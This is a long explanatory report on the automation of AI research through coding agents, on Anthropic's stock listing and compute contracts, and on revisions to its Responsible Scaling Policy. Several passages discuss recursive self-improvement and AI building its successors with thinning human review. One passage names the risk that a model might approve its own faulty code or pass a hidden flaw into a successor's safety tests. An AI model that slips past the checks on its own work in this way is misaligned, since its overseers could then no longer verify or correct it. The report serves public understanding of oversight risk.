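Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. That charge does not depend on why the chatbot flattered people. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, and that nobody has yet proved the allegations in court. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, reminders to take breaks and protections for different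 ages, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. OpenAI says it retired GPT-4o in February 2026 and has added better safety features since, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*.

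## Coding assistants and the automation of AI research

A user's thumbs-up is weak evidence that a chatbot's advice was good, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Code is easier to evaluate because a computer can run it and check whether it works. This helped make programming one of the first large markets for AI. AI companies also employ many programmers, so the coding tools they sold to customers could speed up work on their own next models. If this goes far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

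### Why programming came early

Programmers are expensive, so employers will pay for even a modest saving of their time. If a programmer costs $100 an hour and a tool saves five hours a month, the tool is worth up to $500 a month. Programmers can also reject a bad suggestion before it does any harm.

Coding also suits reinforcement learning. A developer can give a model thousands of programming problems with tests that a correct program must pass, so a computer can score every attempt. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes striking gains from reinforcement learning in subjects with easily checked answers, mostly without larger training runs. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software. Scores rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years, according to Anthropic's June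 2026 statement *When AI builds itself*.

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to check. Even in programming, passing tests is an imperfect measure of good code, since a program can pass them all and still be difficult for another engineer to understand and change.

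Anthropic did especially well in this market. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) put its share of business use at 42% for coding and 32% overall. An Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions found that people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold at OpenAI. Coding customers therefore help pay for Anthropic's next models, whether or not its own staff use Claude Code.

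### Two forecasts

Some researchers once hoped to make AI safe by building systems that gave advice and left every action to a person. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that markets would favour agents, which act for themselves. Having a person approve each step is slow and expensive, so companies that don't require it will tend to beat those that do. Branwen also expected agents to become more capable, because they can choose which experiments to run and which data to learn from.

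Coding tools have largely moved from giving advice to acting on their own. Anthropic's engineers first copied short pieces of code from a chatbot into their own files. The amount of code each engineer added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. The models were improving throughout, so greater independence explains only part of the rise. Some tools that only advise, such as Cursor's Tab, remain in use.

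Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described how AI might automate its own development piece by piece. Drexler pictured many AI services, each with a limited task, and some would help build or improve others. Progress could then accelerate even if no machine rewrote itself or had long-term goals of its own, and people could still decide what to build.

This is close to how Anthropic now works. Claude writes code, an automated Claude reviewer looks for faults in it, other copies run experiments, and people choose the goals. Drexler stressed specialised services, but one general model now does many of these jobs. If that model has a blind spot, it may write a faulty program and then approve it.

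### How much of the work AI does

Before Claude Code's first release in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain because it counts lines of code without measuring their value. Some of the extra code does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the time a person would have needed to write it overstates how much sooner Anthropic's next model will be ready. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

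In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expresses doubt that this means employees did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Anthropic also expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than its staff estimated.

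Tests with fixed goals give firmer evidence. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on the open research problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and those of a model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

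Claude is getting better at judging what to try next in research, but it is not fully reliable. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, asked several models to suggest a better step, and had another copy of Claude compare the suggestions with the researcher's choices. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

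### METR's time horizons

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) put the best models' horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

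METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that by November 2026 recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

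A model that finishes a week-long task in a test may still be unable to replace an employee for a week. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and most real work has no automatic check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

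Agents do much worse on real work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses this data and similar data from Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice, because machine-scorable tests leave out the messiness of real work.

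Naam is right that nobody should read METR's horizon as a forecast for a whole job. But the two measurements also differ in ways largely unrelated to messiness. A researcher who knows OpenAI's code well may finish a task in two hours that would take an equally skilled newcomer much longer. OpenAI also warns that its staff may give agents different kinds of work as the models improve. Both measures rose quickly in 2026, and OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks went from 13% to 35% between March and October.

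### Why faster coding need not speed up research equally

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if coding takes up 30% of the time spent on AI research and becomes ten times faster, it then takes 3% of the original time. The other work still takes 70%, so the research takes 73% of the original time, which makes it about 1.4 times faster.

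| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

Even instant coding would hardly speed up research more than coding ten times faster, because the rest of the work would still take as long. Anthropic ran into this problem when its engineers began producing code faster than people could review it. Experiments also need chips, and faster coding doesn't shorten a training run that takes weeks.

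However, the share of work that AI speeds up can grow. At OpenAI, agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If agents become reliable at more kinds of work, that share rises, and the gains get larger with each row of the table. Doubling the overall pace would take a tenfold speed-up in about 56% of the work.

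### Two developers measure their own pace

The best evidence of a large acceleration comes from Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

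Employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company would fit Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain, though inflated self-reports could also explain the gap. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

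Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explaining that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other companies go faster. This worry is reasonable, but it means that competition both encourages the acceleration and keeps the public from examining it.

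OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of a capability index published by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That would make progress about 17% faster, although the periods overlap and the methods may differ. OpenAI's specialists also credited people with most of the main ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models. Yet the median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, so OpenAI evidently considers the agents' work valuable.

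### Closing the loop

Anthropic calls the point at which AI can build and train its own successors "closing the loop." In a June statement, it said that this has not happened and is not inevitable. People still choose which problems matter and which results to trust, and models may never learn to do this well. But Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from small steps, in which researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, automating the routine work would greatly speed up research even if people kept supplying all the important ideas.

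The effect would be much larger if every generation of AI sped up work on the next. Suppose each new model takes 12 months to build without AI. If AI doubles the pace of research once, a new model arrives every six months. If every model doubles the pace again, the gaps shrink to six months, then three, then six weeks. Diminishing returns could prevent this, because ideas may get harder to find and experiments will still need compute. One year of faster progress at one company is too little evidence to tell which effect is stronger.

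Anthropic's prospectus includes closing the loop in the company's business plan. The blogger thezvi, who fears that such a loop would probably end in disaster, reads it as the core of the plan and takes Anthropic to be claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. This may be blunter than the filing itself, and any prospectus has to warn investors about competition. But if all frontier developers believe they will fall behind without automated research, they will race to achieve it. In June, Anthropic said that a slowdown would probably be good if it could be effective, but warned that it might let less cautious developers catch up.

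### Private use and public release

The automation of AI research could begin without anyone deciding on it. Managers trained models to code because customers would pay for it and computers could check the results. Engineers used the tools because they saved time. Letting a model run its own code or review someone else's was another practical choice about how to get work done. Each of these people could have refused, but only for one product or team, so no single choice determined whether AI research would be automated.

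A developer's management comes closest to deciding to automate AI research when it lets staff use a new model to build the next one. It could limit that use or require a waiting period first. But the company would immediately give up faster research, while the safety benefit would be uncertain and go mostly to other people.

A released model earns money and gets far more scrutiny than one used privately. Customers find its faults, independent researchers test it and rivals compare it with their own models. A model kept inside the company can still speed up research, and rivals cannot distil it by training their own models on its outputs. But a hidden flaw in that model could affect the code, experiments and safety tests for its successor before anyone outside the company has tried the original.

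Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from models that the public could not use. Between July and October 2026, the company finished training three of them, which METR's assessment calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. These models make it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the usual pace had otherwise continued. Someone who looked only at public models could make that argument, as thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

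A company's public reports can give outsiders a less complete picture than its private ones. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and considered a higher figure plausible. Anthropic let METR see that version, but *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) points out that the company decides how much access evaluators get.

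In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for a law that would require independent tests of the largest models, including tests of their ability to automate AI research, and let the government block their deployment. If the government could block only public release, a developer could still use a dangerous model internally for months. OpenAI wants laboratories to be required to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. Such reports would help outsiders notice an acceleration sooner, but would not give them the power to stop it.

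## Anthropic's stock market listing and its contracts for compute

Anthropic's managers could slow their own research, but the company has committed to paying for compute for many years, whether or not it has new models to run on it. Its listing on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 made the size of these commitments public. If a developer can spend so much that it can no longer afford to slow down, this should be visible in Anthropic's accounts.

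### Income, cash and commitments

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to The Tech Portal. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice because customers wanted more than its chips could supply. This compute cost much more than it would have under long contracts. Anthropic also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Excluding such items, it reported an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion.

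Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is much less alarming than it looks, because about $94 billion of it is an accounting charge. The charge arose mostly because Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. thezvi points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $131 billion on hand.

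At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. In the listing, investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, and seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price. About $2 billion of the proceeds went to the seven founders, who sold some of their own shares, and the company received about $105 billion before fees.

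Anthropic's commitments are far larger than its cash. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts them at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with payments running to 2045. About $320 billion of this is purchase commitments and the rest is leases, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that set no fixed sum.

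The best evidence of how much Anthropic could cancel is a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that the draft covered at least $518 billion of spending with six partners, and that Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use for about 80% of it. Contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker Broadcom make up that 80%, at $413.7 billion. If Anthropic uses less of Google's cloud than it promised, it must pay Google the difference. The rest was a contract with xAI, now part of SpaceX, that Anthropic could mostly cancel with 90 days' notice, and a looser agreement with the chipmaker AMD. The share may differ for the $900.9 billion, which includes commitments that the draft's total left out.

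### Could Anthropic afford to wait?

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year. Its filing of 2 November listed $69.8 billion of payments due on these contracts within twelve months, slightly more than all of that revenue. A filing eight days later raised the amount due to $70.7 billion.

Anthropic is less fragile than the comparison suggests, because its revenue is still growing and it has a lot of cash. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* reports that by the end of October revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, $10 billion more than a month earlier.

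If revenue instead never grew again, Anthropic would still have committed payments totaling $451.6 billion up to the end of 2030, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share* (2026). After $70.7 billion in the first year, the remaining payments average about $117 billion a year. Costs other than compute come to roughly $18 billion a year on Anthropic's adjusted figures.

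| Period | Committed payments per year | Other costs per year | Revenue per year | Shortfall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | $18 billion | $68 billion | $21 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $117 billion | $18 billion | $68 billion | $67 billion |

The shortfalls add up to about $240 billion, and Anthropic has about $237 billion in cash, so its money would last until around the end of 2030 even with no growth. A short delay is a much smaller problem. If waiting three months cost Anthropic a third of its revenue for that quarter, it would lose $5.7 billion, or 2.4% of its cash. Anthropic delayed one training run over security concerns and still held a record share sale.

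This rough estimate leaves out taxes, interest and the agreements without fixed sums, and revenue could fall if customers moved to a rival's newer model. But Anthropic could cancel most of the SpaceX contract. At full capacity that contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), so cancelling could save up to $37 billion a year.

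Under its contracts, Anthropic could therefore afford a delay of months, but several years without growth would hurt it financially. To cover the payments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 without using its savings, Anthropic would need about $135 billion of revenue a year, twice its third-quarter pace. To keep compute at or below that quarter's 58% share of revenue, it would need about $200 billion a year, three times that pace.

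Both targets are plausible for a company whose revenue grew 47% in a single quarter. Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to reach $136 billion in 2027 and more than $600 billion in 2030, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion… Or $1.0 Trillion* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. But Goldman also expects Anthropic to spend more cash than it takes in every year until 2030.

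Goldman was the lead bank on the share sale, so it had a reason to be optimistic. Before SpaceX's listing in June, which Goldman also led, the bank forecast that SpaceX's AI revenue would grow from $3.2 billion in 2025 to $322 billion in 2030. If both forecasts are right, customers will pay these two developers more than $900 billion in 2030. Anthropic will probably sign more contracts before then, and each one will raise the revenue it needs.

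### Why frequent new models pay

Because Anthropic's costs are largely fixed and its revenue depends on use, a small change in use has a large effect on profit. Suppose a developer has fixed costs of $10 billion a year and earns $12 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. If a new model attracts 10% more use and the developer has spare chips to run it, revenue rises by $1.2 billion at little extra cost, and profit rises by 60%. If a rival's model takes away 10% of use, profit falls by 60%. A developer's profit can therefore depend heavily on whether its models are a few months ahead of its rivals' or a few months behind.

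Anthropic warns investors that customers could cut their spending or switch to cheaper or open-source models, as The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports. New models help keep these customers and can also be cheaper to run. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, partly through greater efficiency, and Anthropic says this did not reduce its margins.

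But having to pay for chips does not by itself force a developer to train new models on them. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic used at most 27% of its compute to serve customers and about two-thirds or more for training, research and internal work. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion and revenue was $16.3 billion. Customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so it could have earned more in the short run by moving some chips from training to serving customers.

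Over a longer period, Anthropic's models would fall behind and customers would leave. The pressure will also grow when the compute now on order arrives. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and if it has overestimated demand, it will need a popular new model to use the spare capacity.

### Suppliers who are also investors

The seven suppliers that bought shares in the listing were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Several had combined investments with sales before. In late 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced they would invest up to $15 billion after Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. InterCapital describes a larger deal from April 2026, in which Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100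 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

Critics call Amazon's investment in Anthropic circular financing because the money comes back to Amazon as sales. The investment could pay for up to a quarter of what Anthropic agreed to buy, so Amazon is in effect selling compute at a discount and taking shares in return. This helps Anthropic grow sooner than it could by selling shares only to outsiders. If demand for AI falls, though, Amazon could lose both sales and the value of its Anthropic shares.

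Circular financing between Anthropic and its suppliers is too small to explain most of the company's growth. The suppliers' $26 billion equals less than 3% of Anthropic's commitments, and most of the money raised in the listing came from other investors.

Some suppliers are also creditors or customers. Broadcom's equipment leases, worth about $161 billion, let Anthropic use chips now and pay for them over several years, as with a loan. SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic, buys its models and sells a rival model, Grok. SpaceX and Microsoft are among the few customers that provide a large portion of Anthropic's revenue, according to Boston 25 News. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from sales through large technology partners. Anthropic warns that the incentives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned"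 with its own.

If Anthropic slowed down, most of these suppliers would still receive their contracted payments, but they would lose future orders and probably some of their share value. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much any of them stands to lose. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, notes that Google and Amazon report their contracts with Anthropic only within larger totals.

### The wider build-out

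*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Anthropic's committed payments through 2030 equal about 6% of that. The large cloud companies do much of the building and have sharply raised their planned spending. SemiAnalysis found that analysts' forecasts of Google's capital spending in 2026 had roughly doubled, and that smaller cloud companies had no spare chips to rent out.

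Cloud companies have to order data centres before they know who will use them. Building too little loses them customers to competitors with spare capacity. If they build too much, they can try to attract more AI developers, so they too have an interest in developers releasing new models often.

This build-out limits what one developer can achieve by slowing down alone. While chips are scarce, any compute Anthropic gave up would probably go to someone else. SpaceX, for example, could use the returned chips to train Grok. Anthropic could avoid this by keeping the chips and using them to serve customers or do safety research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that the top companies should avoid using their compute to improve models. Judging by its finances, Anthropic could probably follow this advice for some time, but doing so would hurt it more as its rivals' models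 improved.

### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic's owners have unusually little power over it. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes each group's rights, and thezvi adds a point about the employees.

| Group | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Does not run the company |
| Seven founders | Hold 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other three directors | On general votes alone, cannot remove the trust's directors |
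| Employees | Hold special shares with votes on a few matters; on thezvi's reading, can join the founders to overrule the trust | No say through these shares on ordinary matters |
| Public shareholders | Hold at most 49.9% of general votes | Cannot win a vote against the founders, even if united |
| Suppliers with non-voting shares | None, except where the law requires a vote | Cannot vote against a slowdown |

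Kingston, a business ethicist, notes that directors elected by the trust became a majority of the board in April 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). The directors it elects could do so, since boards normally have that power. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's crisis that year, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a similar crisis could happen there.

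If the founders decided to slow down, shareholders could not outvote them. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law also would not require them to put profit first. But if the founders wanted to hurry and the trust objected, they might overrule it with the employees' help. The structure therefore does much more to let the founders slow down than to protect the public if they hurry.

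KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic uses a Nasdaq exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. This further strengthens the founders' position. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a competent governance body but lacks a focus on AI safety. The trust's power will grow once most founders have left and their special share expires.

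### Does commercial success protect safety?

In the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests and lower the share price. It also warns that it might have to withdraw, retrain or modify models "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Yet it describes capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing" in its culture, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. These statements can all be true, since a safer model may sell better while a delay still costs money. But thezvi thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

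Anthropic argues that a successful developer can influence the others. It says such a company can study the most capable models, show rivals that safeguards are affordable and speak to governments with more authority. Anthropic presents the listing as a step towards reducing AI's risks. Observer reports that Amodei, in his September 2026 call for a slowdown, argued that Anthropic had shown "that it’s possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined his call, but Anthropic released its most powerful model yet ten days later.

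Critics disagree about what the danger is. In his Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Michael Hiltzik objects that shareholders have no voice and must trust seven founders to do the right thing. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Others fear that investors will weaken the safeguards over time. Before the prospectus became public, Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that a supermajority of investors could end the trust's role.

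Investors can put pressure on Anthropic without votes by selling their shares. At the listing price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. That is 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so the price makes sense only if investors expect enormous growth. News of a long delay would probably lower the share price. Employees paid partly in shares would then lose money, and raising capital would become more expensive for Anthropic. Amodei told CNBC that the company hopes to borrow more, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. The founders would also lose money. Their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price, although they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

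With $237 billion in hand, Anthropic could ignore a lower share price for a while if its founders wanted to. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critique that Anthropic has no clear way of deciding when it would halt. Without one, the founders would have to weigh an uncertain danger against an immediate and visible loss each time they considered halting.

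## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and other promises to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous AI abilities, once included a rule for when the company would halt development. Such a rule is an attempt to decide when to stop before a finished product is waiting for release. But it covers only one company, which judges its own compliance and can rewrite the rule.

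### The 2023 policy

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy dealt with catastrophes that a model would directly cause, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic modeled these on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle dangerous germs.

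| Level | Abilities | Safeguards for holding the model | Safeguards for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 (Claude 2 in 2023) | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be much use | Protection against opportunistic thieves | Usage rules and training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of copying itself without help | Security that criminals are unlikely to defeat and states could defeat only at significant expense | Experts try to get catastrophic help from the model and fail |

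Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model. It also promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

The pause depended on tests giving early enough warning. Anthropic planned to test a model every time its effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips, grew fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could then grow fourfold and still have only two-thirds of the dangerous amount at the next. If a test triggered the warning and the safeguards weren't ready, training would stop. If the model had already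 passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock it down and consider deleting it.

Two other promises made the pause more credible. Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It also said that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe.

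A year later Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. More fundamentally, it could not confidently predict how far a model was from the dangerous level, so it could not be sure the sixfold margin existed.

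### How the promise changed

In October 2024, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a commitment "not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But the new version had a much wider exception based on what rivals did. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, trace the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

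In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. The same month it put ASL-3 safeguards in place, because it could no longer make a good case that its newest model posed little risk of helping people build biological weapons.

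The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Exception only for an extreme emergency |
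| October 2024 | Do not train or release | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches the same threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if it needs time to match rivals that all have strong safeguards |

The promises to delay in the 2026 version apply only to "highly capable" models, which could roughly double the pace of AI progress or do something comparable in another sensitive field. They also apply only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the catastrophic risks. In a close race with even one careless developer, neither condition holds, and Anthropic's management decides whether to delay. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks fit, which any company can already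 do.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskier internal ones. If it goes ahead with a model largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This requirement is the closest thing in the new policy to a real decision point, because named people must consider the state of the industry, not just a single model.

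### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

The main reason Anthropic gave was competition. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement accompanying the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high either. Stronger models were also available by the time such studies finished. Stopping on such evidence would have put Anthropic at a serious disadvantage and might not have persuaded anyone else to stop.

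Some of the expected safeguards were also not yet achievable. The research institute RAND had concluded that security against top-priority attacks by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But a promise to stop gives the people who run the tests a reason not to find danger, and the pressure grows the more stopping would hurt the company.

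Karnofsky also denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because some developers close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also gain when the other side holds back, so this alone doesn't settle whether the companies are in one. That depends on whether those developers would join a pause if everyone else did. If so, a binding agreement could work; otherwise, only governments could stop them.

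### Critics of the change

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. In a companion post, thezvi objects that no step in the new policy can block a release and that Anthropic has dropped the preparations that would keep it able to pause. Those preparations matter more now that Anthropic has committed so much money to compute and has no rule setting money aside for a halt.

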